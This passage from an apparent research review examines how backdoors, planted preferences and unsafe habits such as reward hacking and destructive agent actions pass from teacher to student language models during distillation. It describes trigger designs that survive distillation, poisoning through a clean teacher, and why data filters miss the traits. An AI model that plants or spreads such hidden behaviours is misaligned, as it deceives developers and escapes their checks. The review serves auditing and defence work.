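It also means that the student's developer had a much better chance of catching the problem than the paper's defence tests suggest. Perplexity, three standard bias detectors and a grading model all failed to pick out the altered examples, but the researchers ran these tests on examples meant for the *teacher's* training set. Counting company names in the student's dataset, which they did not test, would have exposed the advertising. A narrower attack would be harder to spot. With 25 altered examples from a single task, the teacher advertised in 69.4% of its responses to that task and the student in 76.9%, and neither advertised on other tasks.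 The student's dataset would then contain about 350 advertisements, all within that one task.

Some planted habits can't be found by counting how often a name appears. One teacher set 76% of its children's poems in the United States without being asked, and its student did so in 89%. Another teacher added meat dishes to 46.8% of its recipe summaries, and its student did so in 72.4%. As a defence, Chaudhari and colleagues propose writing rules for each task and having a grading model check every example against them. For instance, a summary of a product review must not suggest other products, and code may import only approved libraries. They did not test this defence, and it would miss any behaviour the rules don't cover.

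### Backdoors that stay hidden during distillation

A backdoor should be harder to pass on than an advertising habit. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the teacher never writes the planted behaviour, and the student has nothing to imitate. In the algebra of the previous section, JD is close to zero on prompts without the trigger.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found that ordinary backdoors mostly disappear. They took six versions of Llama 2 with backdoors that make the model answer harmful requests, and trained clean copies to match their token probabilities on everyday prompts. With the trigger present, the teachers answered between 10% and 93% of harmful requests, while all six students answered less than 6%. The everyday prompts almost never contained the triggers, because the designers of these backdoors had chosen rare ones to avoid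 setting them off by accident.

The researchers then used triggers made of several common words that seldom occur together. Each word alone shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the planted behaviour, and everyday prompts often contain such words. The teacher's text looks normal because the full combination rarely appears, but a student trained on the probabilities gradually learns the link between the words and the behaviour. These backdoors reached success rates of about 60% in students. The attacker has to guess roughly what kind of prompts people will use for distillation, but often does not need to know the exact dataset.

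Some of these rates look weaker when compared with the students' behaviour without the trigger. One Qwen student answered 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it, so distillation had mostly made it less safe in general. A Mistral student of a Llama teacher showed no effect from the trigger, answering 20.7% of harmful requests with it and 21.1% without it. A backdoor that switches the model's language gave a much clearer result. With the same pair of models, the student answered in French 68.6% of the time with the trigger and 3.3% without it. De Muri and colleagues leave defences to later work.

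*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* used one trigger of this kind and three ordinary ones to make teacher models refuse to answer. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.72% of the triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.19% for untrained models. Students trained on token probabilities averaged 20.5%, and one Gemma student reached 85.5% with the trigger made of common words. These students usually refused in their own words, and a search of their responses for the exact sentence the teachers had learned found no matches.

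Ordinary triggers also partly transferred, with refusal rates of up to 46% in the same Gemma model. This does not fit De Muri and colleagues' result. It may be easier to teach a safety-trained model to refuse than to answer harmful requests, but neither study tested that.

The same researchers trained other teachers on GPQA questions, including the ones later used for testing. Unlike a backdoor, this benchmark knowledge reached students through text. Students gained an average of 4.8 points from the teachers' answers to general questions and 3.2 points from lists of numbers. The researchers' explanation is that benchmark training changes a teacher's output a little almost everywhere, while a backdoor leaves it unchanged until the trigger appears.

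The evidence from number lists is weaker than it looks. The GPQA test has 198 questions, so a gain of 3.2 points is about six more correct answers. In a control experiment with the smallest Qwen student, number lists from the benchmark-trained teacher raised the score by 3.5 points, while lists from a teacher that had never trained on the benchmark raised it by 2.0, a difference of three questions. The evidence is stronger on ARC-Challenge, a science test for which the teacher had seen only separate practice questions. The same student gained 6.3 points there with the benchmark-trained teacher's numbers and lost 2.6 with the ordinary teacher's. However, Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC-Challenge, and most of the results come from a single training run.

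### When the training prompts contain the trigger

The attack is much easier if the attacker can also insert the trigger into some of the training prompts, because the teacher will then write the planted behaviour into the student's data. A developer who gathers prompts from public sources could collect some of these prompts.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, asked whether the student gets such a backdoor from its teacher at all. They used teachers that refuse whenever a prompt contains a certain meaningless two-letter string. Students trained on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which had the string added. The researchers measured selectivity,

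S = A − C

where A is the share of prompts with the string that the model refuses, and C is the average share it refuses when the prompt contains some other two-letter string. A model that refuses after any odd ending has a high A but a selectivity near zero. For comparison, other students trained without a teacher, on human-written answers plus the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered prompts. These are the average results with the string at the end of the prompt:

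| Model family | Teacher | Student of that teacher | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |

The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well from 150 examples alone, so the teacher's backdoor added little. The Llama students were more selective than their teachers, which often refused after the wrong string too. Only the Qwen student, the smallest at half a billion parameters, needed the teacher. Training on the teacher's text without its probabilities was enough to give this student a selectivity of 0.398. The teacher mattered more when the string appeared at random places in the prompt. Gemma students then reached 0.537 with a teacher and 0.098 without one.

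These students, unlike those in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, learned a backdoor from text, probably because their training data included the triggered prompts and refusals. This makes an auditor's job easier, because 150 identical refusals of harmless requests are easy to find. Finding the same backdoor in a teacher and its student therefore does not prove that the teacher's backdoor caused the student's.

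On-policy distillation removes even that clue, because the student writes the responses and the teacher only scores them. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put a trigger in 2% of the prompts and compared training methods, using Llama-3.2-3B as both teacher and student. The student gave harmful answers to 89.2% of triggered requests after on-policy distillation, compared with 56.7% after training on the teacher's text. Without the trigger, the rates were 15.8% and 6.7%, so the trigger raised them by 73.3 and 50.0 points respectively. Both increases varied by more than ten points between runs.

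Fu and colleagues removed all of the student's harmful responses before the teacher scored its writing, but the backdoor still passed on at similar rates. Averaging the teacher's log probabilities for each prompt with and without the trigger brought the gap close to zero. The backdoor is therefore transmitted through the difference between those two sets of scores. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot compute that average, so the method is more useful for explaining the transfer than for preventing it.

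A developer might choose on-policy distillation to make a model safer. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) found in experiments with Qwen2.5 models that a safety teacher can pass on a hidden backdoor to students of its own size and smaller, although the smaller ones may need more triggered examples. In the same-size experiments, the students gave fewer harmful answers than before when the trigger was absent, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement.

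### Bad data with a clean teacher

Tampered responses can be enough to plant a backdoor, as happened with the students trained without a teacher. Planting one should be harder when a clean teacher supplies the training signal, because the teacher will not react to the trigger and its outputs will contradict the attacker's.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on image classifiers in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*. The trigger was a small white square, and the attacker wanted the student to classify pictures of deer with the square as frogs. Mislabelling such pictures worked almost every time when the student learned from the labels, but almost never when it learned only from the clean teacher's predictions. The attack still worked, however, if the altered pictures were ones the teacher mistook for frogs. The student then learned to associate the square with frogs, even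 though the square had no such effect on the teacher.

Altering 10% of the deer pictures, or about 1% of the whole dataset, gave a success rate of about 75% and hardly changed the student's accuracy on normal pictures. Ma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, discarding pictures whose predicted label changes after a slight alteration and looking for groups of similar pictures that the teacher keeps assigning to an unrelated class.

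For reasoning data, the closest equivalent would be choosing questions that make a sound teacher write slanted or faulty traces. An attacker would not need to tamper with the teacher or its traces, and an answer check would catch only the faults that made the final answer wrong. The image experiments make this attack worth testing, but they cannot show whether it would work on a language model.

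## Does filtering the data stop the transfer?

Filtering can stop a trait or an attack that leaves a recognisable sign in the text. It works much less well when each example carries only a little of the trait. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried eleven defences against a hidden preference, including some that no real developer could use. None stopped it reliably.

### What each filter needs

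A word-list filter deletes any example that contains a listed word, so whoever writes the list must know the trait and guess how it might show. Draganov and colleagues used lists of about 100 patterns to clean their own data. The list for the United Kingdom includes "sterling" and "Yorkshire pudding", but also "lovely" and "brilliant", so it removes a lot of unrelated text.

A word-frequency filter does not require knowing the trait. It compares each word's share of the suspect data with its share of a reference dataset:

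ratio(w) = f(w, suspect) / f(w, reference)

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The filter deletes every example containing a word whose ratio is above a threshold. It works only if similar clean data is available and the trait makes particular words much more common.

A model grader compares each example with a description of the problem, which someone must supply or a model must guess. In the basic version that Draganov and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1-mini looked through up to 1,000 examples for suspicious themes and then checked the whole dataset for them.

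Embedding filters represent each example's meaning as a vector, then look for vectors far from the rest. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that poisoned examples are often outliers, so this method suits conventional attacks. But if one teacher wrote the whole dataset, there may be no normal group to compare the bad examples with.

A trained classifier learns to tell clean data from altered data using labelled examples, which a defender rarely has. Paraphrasing doesn't require detecting altered data, because another model rewrites every example. This should destroy a signal in the wording, but it can't remove one in the meaning, and a paraphraser with a trait of its own could add a new signal.

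### What a filter removes and what it leaves

Suppose an attacker has altered 1% of 100,000 traces. A filter catches 80% of the altered traces and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones.

| | Altered | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 800 | 9,900 |
| Kept | 200 | 89,100 |

Only 800 of the 10,700 flagged traces are altered, or about 7.5%. A person checking them by hand would read about 13 traces for each altered one. If a is the altered share, c the share of altered traces caught and f the false positive rate, the filter is right about

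ac / (ac + (1 − a)f)

of what it flags. To be right half the time here, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.8%. This imaginary filter is already much better than the graders that Chaudhari and colleagues tried on altered reasoning traces.

Losing 9,900 clean traces may be acceptable, since a developer can generate more. The 200 altered traces that remain are a bigger worry. Filtering reduces the altered share of the data from 1% to 0.22%. According to *Countdown-Code*, about 1% of reward-hacking traces in distillation data is enough for a student to learn to reward-hack. The reduction might help, but the 1% result does not establish a safe level.

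### Where filters work

Before testing their own attack, Draganov and colleagues checked their filters on other researchers' attacks. One dataset contained a backdoor with the made-up trigger "BadMagick". The word-frequency filter and the basic grader both caught every example with the trigger. The word-frequency filter flagged none of the other examples, and the grader flagged 6% of them, some of which were harmful anyway.

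Filters needed more information to catch less obvious attacks. A grader with a description of the attack caught every bad example in a dataset that gives models a Hitler persona, and in another built around Israeli dishes. Word frequencies exposed the first dataset but caught no bad examples in the second. The researchers also mixed 1,035 ordinary multiple-choice answers with 1,035 that secretly encoded information. When told the code, GPT-5 separated the two sets without a mistake.

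Earlier filters worked well against inserted triggers. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) describes one that relied on poisoned examples being unusually robust to small changes in the text. It reduced the success of some attacks by up to 97%.

Filtering also works well on knowledge that a model can learn only from text about the subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from pretraining data. Filtering individual tokens slowed how quickly their largest models learned medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. A model can learn a preference or a habit, however, from text about something else. Even a trait with obvious signs may survive after those signs are removed, as Google DeepMind found when it deleted the prompts about dates.

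### A preference hidden in short answers

The *Phantom Transfer* experiments used two teacher models, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, which were instructed to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teachers answered the 52,000 everyday prompts in the public Alpaca dataset as briefly as possible. The researchers then deleted any answer that matched a word list or that a grader rated even slightly favourable to the target in any of three readings.

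After filtering, the data looks like a dataset for teaching short answers. For example, when asked who wrote *Jane Eyre*, the teacher replied "Charlotte Bronte." In the main experiments, the teacher with the preference wrote every answer, so they resemble choosing a bad teacher more than an outsider altering 1% of a good dataset.

The researchers trained four students on the answers, then asked each one 50 questions about its favourites, such as its favourite religion or country, and counted how often it named the target. In each cell below, the first figure is for Gemma's data and the second is for GPT-4.1's.

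| Student | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80%, 96% | 84%, 92% | 16%, 2% | 44%, 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66%, 20% | 76%, 42% | 65%, 0% | 46%, 62% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 62%, 10% | 92%, 34% | 18%, 0% | 34%, 10% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 42%, 40% | 74%, 68% | 2%, 2% | 10%, 28% |

The averages are 51% for Gemma's data and 37% for GPT-4.1's. Students trained on Gemma's answers without the instruction named the target 0.25% of the time. GPT-4.1 produced no effective data about Stalin, perhaps because it would not adopt the role.

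Transfer varies more between targets than these four suggest. In another experiment with 30 public figures, the largest student, Gemma-3-27B, became at least 10 percentage points more likely to name each of 11 of them. The increase was 54 points for Neil Armstrong and zero for Pablo Picasso. Traits other than preferences also transferred. After training on 5,000 answers from a teacher given the relevant instruction, a Llama student claimed to be conscious in 56% of its answers, compared with 16% after clean training.

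A developer might notice that training on the answers with a hidden preference lowered students' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini scored between 23% and 36% after training on those answers, compared with 56% after training on Gemma's ordinary brief answers. Gemma students fell from 43% to between 9% and 27%. But a developer who had only the tainted dataset might blame the drop on training for brevity.

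### Share or count?

Draganov and colleagues also mixed the tainted answers with clean ones. A Gemma student trained on 2,000 tainted and 3,000 clean answers picked up the preference about as strongly as one trained on 4,000 tainted and 6,000 clean answers. The share of tainted data mattered more than the count. Earlier research on backdoors found the opposite, that a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples was enough regardless of dataset size.

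The difference makes sense if a preference builds up from many slight leanings. Clean answers pull the student back towards its usual behaviour on the same kinds of prompt, but they rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to weaken the backdoor. Adding clean data is a possible defence against the transfer of preferences, but the developer needs a lot of it from a trusted source.

The number of examples can still matter when all the data comes from a teacher with the trait. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that larger datasets can make such a trait easier to recover, even after a filter has removed explicit mentions of it. The added examples were newly generated rather than repeated. The tainted share stayed at 100%, so this result does not contradict the mixing experiment.

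### Eleven defences

The table shows how often students named the target after each defence. The first four columns are for GPT-4.1 mini trained on Gemma's data, the only combination on which Draganov and colleagues tested all eleven defences. The last column averages all four students and all four targets. "Informed" means the filter had a full description of the attack or, for the word-frequency filter, a clean version of the same dataset.

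| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% | 52% |
| Word frequency, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% | 53% |
| Model grader, basic | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% | 53% |
| Model grader, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% | 48% |
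| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% | 36% |
| Isolation Forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | – |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | – |
| Spectral Signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | – |
| Activation Clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | – |
| Trained classifier | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% | – |

Removing a random tenth of the data raised the average from 51% to 56%, so differences of about five points mean little. By that standard, filtering by word frequency or with graders had no clear effect. The four embedding methods, including Isolation Forest and Activation Clustering, did little better.

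The filters failed mainly because they flagged so little. The word-frequency filters flagged 4% to 5% of the tainted answers, and often picked out only code formatting. The basic version flagged almost as much in clean data, at 3.6%. The informed grader flagged between 1.4% and 5.8%. Since the biased teacher had written every answer, at least 94% of its answers stayed in the training set.

Some of the informed grader's choices look sensible. From the Catholic data, it removed an answer that rhymed "spire" with "choir" and another that recommended *Silence*, a film about Jesuit missionaries. From the British data, it removed a party list that included "bin liners". A person who knew the target might see the connection, but would probably overlook each answer in a list of thousands.

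The trained classifier had an even less realistic advantage, since it had learned from labelled answers about these same four targets. It sorted answers into five classes, one clean and four tainted. *Phantom Transfer* gives its accuracy as roughly 30% in the main text and 40% in an appendix, compared with 20% for guessing. The classifier recognised the Stalin data best, and filtering with it reduced that preference to zero, but the other three preferences survived. The Stalin result is hard to interpret because the filtering left only 9,346 answers, and the researchers did not train a student on an equally small random selection.

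Paraphrasing worked best across all four students, reducing the rate from 51% to 36%. Draganov and colleagues call this effect marginal, which understates it, but 36% is still more than a hundred times the rate after training on clean data. For GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut three of the four preferences by more than half but did not reduce the preference for the UK.

The researchers also tested a conditional attack, combining 25,000 tainted answers with 25,000 clean ones to make students favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The students favoured Catholicism more often in response to these prompts than to prompts with unrelated words, and neither the informed grader nor paraphrasing removed the difference. The attack worked much less well with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target.

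### Banning words while the teacher writes

A developer could also ban suspicious words as the teacher writes. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tested such bans on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with 16 traits (eight favourite animals and eight emotions). The teachers wrote number lists, code and four other formats without ordinary words. The researchers found the character that a teacher overused most at a given position, banned it there and had the teacher write again.

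Another overused character appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, but in none of 24 runs with neutral instructions. When the researchers banned every digit, a snail-loving teacher that was supposed to write numbers repeatedly wrote "Snail" instead. After they banned that word, it wrote "snai", and after they banned the first three letters, it wrote words such as "snill" and "snoo". Teachers that learned their trait through fine-tuning showed no chain of overused characters, so the effect may depend on how a teacher acquired the trait.

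The widest ban cut the measured transfer to a quarter of its original level, while changing the circuit that wrote the trait into the teacher's output only halved it. Yet the ban left the character frequencies of a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher 81% as different as before, so a visible difference in the data is a poor measure of what the student will learn. However, a ban that wide would make most reasoning traces impossible to write, since maths solutions need digits.

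### Why does it cross model families?

Number lists from Gemma would have little effect on GPT-4.1, but Gemma's short answers gave it strong preferences. In smaller tests, the short answers also made Llama-3.1-8B name Reagan 74% of the time and Catholicism 40% of the time. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%. The controls never named either target.

Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations from the text they train on. An open question lets the teacher choose a subject, an example or a tone, and those choices can carry associations with Catholicism or Britain that many models have learned. As this explanation would predict, GPT-4.1 mini still acquired the preferences, at rates of 22% to 44%, when trained on an equal mix of the two teachers' data.

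The transfer also depends on how open-ended the prompts are. A Gemma student trained on 5,000 answers favouring Catholicism named it more than half the time when the answers came from the most open-ended prompts, but less than 20% of the time when they came from moderately open-ended ones.

However, nobody has identified the associations, and more explicit data did not always have a stronger effect. When Draganov and colleagues gave the teacher its preference with a steering vector, its answers openly mentioned God and faith, which they did not filter out. Yet students named the target or something closely related in at most 26% of answers, and usually in less than 20%, which the researchers found confusing. Other ways of constructing the vector might work better, but the result is another reason not to judge the risk by how obvious a trait looks.

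### When the meaning stays the same

Another experiment took away the teacher's choice of content. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it reword 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A grader scored each version from 0 to 1 on how faithfully it kept the meaning, and discarded any that scored 0.95 or below. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the versions that passed.

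This student named dolphins 19.1 points and eagles 11.1 points more often than a student trained on a neutral paraphraser's output. Elephants and wolves gained only two or three points, and the result for owls could have been chance. The researchers then used sentences that insulted the animal, including one that called dolphins vicious bullies. Preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points and for eagles by 12.8. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so repeated mentions of the animal do not explain the gain.

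A second automated grader rejected only 1% to 2% of the versions the first had accepted. Among those it flagged from the teachers with an animal preference, the researchers found nine insults that the teacher had softened or reversed, too few to be a likely cause of the transfer. They did not have people check the rest, so subtler changes of meaning remain possible. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports the same kind of transfer in Llama-3.1-8B, where a preference for tigers passed through paraphrased Alpaca data. In each study, the teacher and student were the same model, so neither shows that wording alone can carry a trait between model families.

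### Paraphrasing as a defence

In those experiments the biased model did the paraphrasing. A developer using paraphrasing as a defence would choose a model they trust, which could be the student itself. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* tested this with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher and Llama-3.3-70B as the student. The teacher was told to love owls, wolves or elephants. Its data was 60% answers to Alpaca prompts and 40% solutions to olympiad maths problems. After a word list and a grader had removed visible signs of the preference, Llama rewrote different parts of the data before training on it.

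| What Llama rewrote | Names the animal | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 77% |
| Prompts only | 22% | 78% |
| Answers, in sections | 11% | 73% |
| Answers, all at once | 5% | 53% |

Rewriting the prompts did not reduce accuracy but left much of the preference. Rewriting whole answers nearly eliminated the preference but also removed much of the student's gain in maths. Llama often shortened long solutions considerably, which probably explains part of both effects. Rewriting the answers in sections was a better compromise.

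Paraphrasing may have had less effect in *Phantom Transfer* because there was so little text to rewrite. For example, "Encryption. Firewalls." became "Encryption. Network firewalls.", which changed the wording but kept the teacher's choice of examples. A long solution has much more wording to change, but some of it is the method the student is supposed to learn.

The loss of skill is not inevitable with every kind of data. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared matched teacher-written and student-written versions of data designed to instil a concern for animal welfare or a drive for self-preservation. Student-written reasoning produced a weaker trait and preserved more accuracy on the science test GPQA. But the data was not meant to teach science, so the student had no new skill to lose in the rewriting.

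### Do short answers tell us about long traces?

*Phantom Transfer* may overstate the danger of maths traces. After training, GPT-4.1's answers averaged 33 characters, and the strongest effects came from open-ended prompts, which allow more freedom than a maths problem. In the Qwen and Llama experiment, the olympiad solutions alone passed on little of the animal preference, so the researchers added Alpaca answers.

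Other results suggest that maths data can still pose a risk. In *Phantom Transfer*, tainted answers to narrow questions strengthened the effect of tainted answers to open-ended ones, so tainted maths data could strengthen the effect of other tainted data in the training mix. Askin and colleagues also passed broad misalignment to student models through maths solutions. A teacher makes many more choices in a reasoning trace than in a short solution, including which approaches to try and when to check its work. Those choices might carry a trait even when the answer can't, but the eleven defences have not been tested on such traces.

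The closest test on longer records is in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), which used the actions of AI agents. A teacher that favoured destructive actions produced 1,200 records of its work. A word filter had removed visible signs of the trait from these records, and a model grader then found only one more to remove, a command that the filter had missed. The students' average score for destructive behaviour was 35.5% without the grader and 41.8% with it. The increase is probably noise, since one student went from 8.8% to 27.8% after that single record was removed.

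## Can a dataset be audited before training?

A filter checks examples one at a time, but a developer choosing a dataset needs to know how a student trained on all of it would behave. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) treats predicting this behavior as a separate task, and reports that neither leading language models nor human annotators can reliably spot risks in a dataset by reading it. Most of the methods that have shown some promise instead measure how a model responds to the data.

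### Recovering the hidden instruction

Hu, Koyejo and Potts introduced SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization) in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* to infer what instruction the teacher was given. In the number-list experiments, a system prompt that never appears in the data changed which numbers the teacher generated. The same model should therefore predict those numbers better with the prompt than without it.

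Let s* be the hidden prompt, s a candidate, and p(y | x, s) the model's probability of giving reply y to request x under that candidate. Averaged over the requests and the teacher's replies, the candidate's loss is

L(s) = H + D(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))

where H is the randomness in the teacher's own choices and D is the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero for the true prompt. Suppose that at some point in a list the teacher writes 7 with probability 60% and 3 with probability 40%. The true prompt then has a loss of 0.673. A candidate that gives each number 50% has a loss of 0.693, and one that gives 7 a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.778. Hu and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no other prompt does equally well.

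A model turns each token of a prompt into a vector. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE first replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, which are easier to tune than words. It tunes them by gradient descent until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The resulting vectors don't match actual words, and replacing each with the nearest token gives mostly nonsense.

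SALVE then prompts the same model to repeat its system prompt. The output is often ordinary sentences that describe the soft prompt, but sometimes it is a stock line about being a helpful assistant. To get better descriptions, SALVE builds them one sentence at a time with a beam search. It samples 64 first sentences and measures the loss on 256 examples with each one as a real system prompt. It keeps the best four, samples 16 continuations of each, and continues this way for 12 rounds. It then returns the description with the lowest loss from any round.

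Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. The average loss on unseen lists was 0.523 with no prompt, 0.410 with the true prompt and 0.437 with SALVE's. SALVE therefore closed

(0.523 − 0.437) / (0.523 − 0.410) ≈ 76%

of the gap. Its prompts named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When the researchers gave these prompts to the original model, it chose the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% under the true prompts and 4% with none.

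Seven other ways of searching for a prompt never named the animal. In one, GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the dataset and proposed prompts over 50 rounds. These described things like a solver of number puzzles and predicted the lists worse than no prompt. Another method closed 63% of the gap with a gibberish prompt. Having the model describe a soft prompt seems to matter most, since an older method that also does this named the animal in 17 of 20 runs. Beam search lowered the loss a little further, but simply keeping the best of many descriptions also succeeded 18 times.

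### How far to trust a recovered prompt

SALVE also found the animal in lists that barely changed two Llama students after the usual training. A positive result therefore doesn't predict what a particular training run will do, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the dataset. The Llama students did acquire preferences when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to their system prompt, or trained only the layer that turns tokens into vectors. A dataset that seems harmless with one training method may pass on a trait with another.

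The researchers also diluted the lists with unrelated numbers. SALVE began to identify the animal at about the dilution where student models began to prefer it.

In all of these tests, the model that searched for the prompt had also written the lists. Developers often train on another model's output, so a test across models is more informative. To run one, Hu and colleagues used Aden-Ali and colleagues' method for selecting existing examples that lean towards a trait. The small model OLMo-2-1B selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs of answers, all cut to 20 tokens, that leaned towards either sycophancy or malice. The researchers then ran SALVE three times on each selection with OLMo-2-1B and with each of four other models. Claude Sonnet 5 read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how the data would change a model, and a second copy judged whether any guess was right. The researchers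 repeated the guessing and judging ten times per prompt.

On the sycophancy data, 10 of the 15 recovered prompts led to a correct guess in at least six of ten attempts, and each model produced at least one of these. The other five led to a correct guess at most once. One of those five told the model to be mean, which is nearly the opposite of sycophancy, and even one of the successful prompts included an irrelevant remark about carbs. Prompts from randomly chosen pairs almost never pointed to either trait, so false alarms were rare. But an auditor who did not already know the trait would have to decide which of three prompts to rely on.

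The proof behind SALVE assumes unlimited data, sampled from the teacher's full distribution and never filtered. SALVE still worked in experiments that broke all three assumptions, so these are not strict requirements in practice. It matters more that the teacher's preference comes from a hidden prompt. When the preference came from a steering vector instead, SALVE named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, the search tested a prompt that named the animal but selected another prompt because it predicted the lists better.

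SALVE returns a single short prompt, which may describe only the most obvious effect of the data, such as its format. This could be a serious problem with real datasets. Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on datasets built to contain something hidden, and leave naturally occurring traits to later work.

### Will the student's first step follow the teacher?

An auditor with access to the teacher's weights can ask how closely the student's first training step would follow the teacher's own change. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, calls this measure coverage. If D is the change in the teacher's weights and d is the student's first step, then

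coverage = (d · D) / (|d| |D|)

This is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the student sets off in the teacher's direction and 0 if it sets off at a right angle. In the earlier example, J = (1, 2), D = (3, −1) and the student's first step was (1, 2), so coverage is

1 / (√5 × √10) ≈ 0.14

or an angle of about 82°. If the teacher's weights had changed by (1, 2) instead, coverage would have been 1. The one-step argument guarantees only that coverage is not negative when teacher and student start from the same weights. Computing its size takes no student training, but the need for the teacher's weights rules out data from closed models such as Gemini.

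In a small network, coverage predicts students' accuracy very well. Madl trained teachers to recognise handwritten digits, then trained students to match some extra outputs of the teachers on random noise. Many students learned to recognise digits even though they never saw any. Across 54 kinds of noise, coverage had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the students' accuracy on digits. The length of the first step predicted accuracy poorly, with a correlation of −0.36.

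Madl then used coverage to predict the results for five new kinds of noise before training any students. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points on average. For noise made up of fine detail, the accuracy predicted from coverage was 81.5% and the student reached 82.5%, although Madl had expected little transfer because digits are mostly smooth shapes.

Coverage in that case was only 0.056, so a score of 0.14 is not low in itself. A threshold that works for one network may not work for another.

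Coverage was much less reliable in language models. Madl trained teachers to favour a single word, such as "seven" or "owl". Students then learned to match the teacher's token probabilities after random text, with the favoured word left out of the loss. In Pythia-410M, the student's probability of producing the word still rose from about 0.007% to about 50%. A separately trained version of Pythia had coverage of 0.07, compared with 0.29 for the student that shared the teacher's starting weights, but it acquired the word slightly more strongly. The student that shared the teacher's starting weights did not acquire more of the trait in any of eight such comparisons, so low coverage would have given false reassurance.

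Madl also tested coverage on 50 words in each of two models. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, coverage scored 0.94 out of 1 at separating the words that transferred from those that did not. In a small Qwen model, it scored 0.49, no better than guessing, and at a false positive rate of 20% it missed 70% of the words that transferred.

### How a masked word gets through

These results seem to contradict the finding that subliminal learning depends on a shared base model. Madl's explanation is that a preference for a word passes to the student by a different mechanism. The last layer of a language model holds an output vector for every token, and related words such as "seven" and "eight" have similar vectors. Leaving "seven" out of the loss still leaves "six" and "eight" in it, and as the student learns to make those more likely, "seven" becomes more likely too. Models trained separately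 on similar text develop similar groups of neighbouring words, so using a different base model gives little protection.

Two experiments support this explanation. When Madl changed the output vector for the favoured word so that it no longer overlapped with its neighbours, the word's probability fell more than 500-fold. An edit of the same size in random directions had no effect. Leaving the neighbours out of the loss also lowered the word's probability, from 49% to 33% without the nearest five, 21% without the nearest 20 and 3% without the nearest 100. Leaving out equally common random words did not change it.

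This resembles Zur and colleagues' idea of entangled tokens, which poorly explained how animal preferences pass through number lists. Madl found the same mechanism in number lists when the trait was a favourite digit, but the digit's probability reached only 1.7%. Overlapping output vectors can therefore carry a preference without being the main way that preferences pass through numbers.

The same thing happened with brand names. For ten brands that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, the average probability rose to 40%, an average increase of about 2,500-fold, although the name was never part of the loss. In free writing, the students mentioned the brand every time, and the original model never did. When a name had several tokens, only the first became more likely, so the model did not learn the whole name. Madl also left out the words on a public blocklist of profanity and personal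 terms. Five toxic words on the list still became at least a thousand times more likely, though Madl had picked words whose neighbours were mostly not on it.

Removing every mention of a brand may therefore not remove a preference for it. Still, these teachers were trained to favor one word very strongly, usually after random text. When Madl used natural text with the word deleted, the increase was 15 percentage points, compared with 49 on random text.

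### A behaviour with no word to look for

Madl's other main test was sycophancy, in this case agreeing with a user's factual claim whether or not it is true. A model that merely says "yes" more often would look sycophantic too, so Madl used the difference

change in agreement with false claims − change in agreement with true claims

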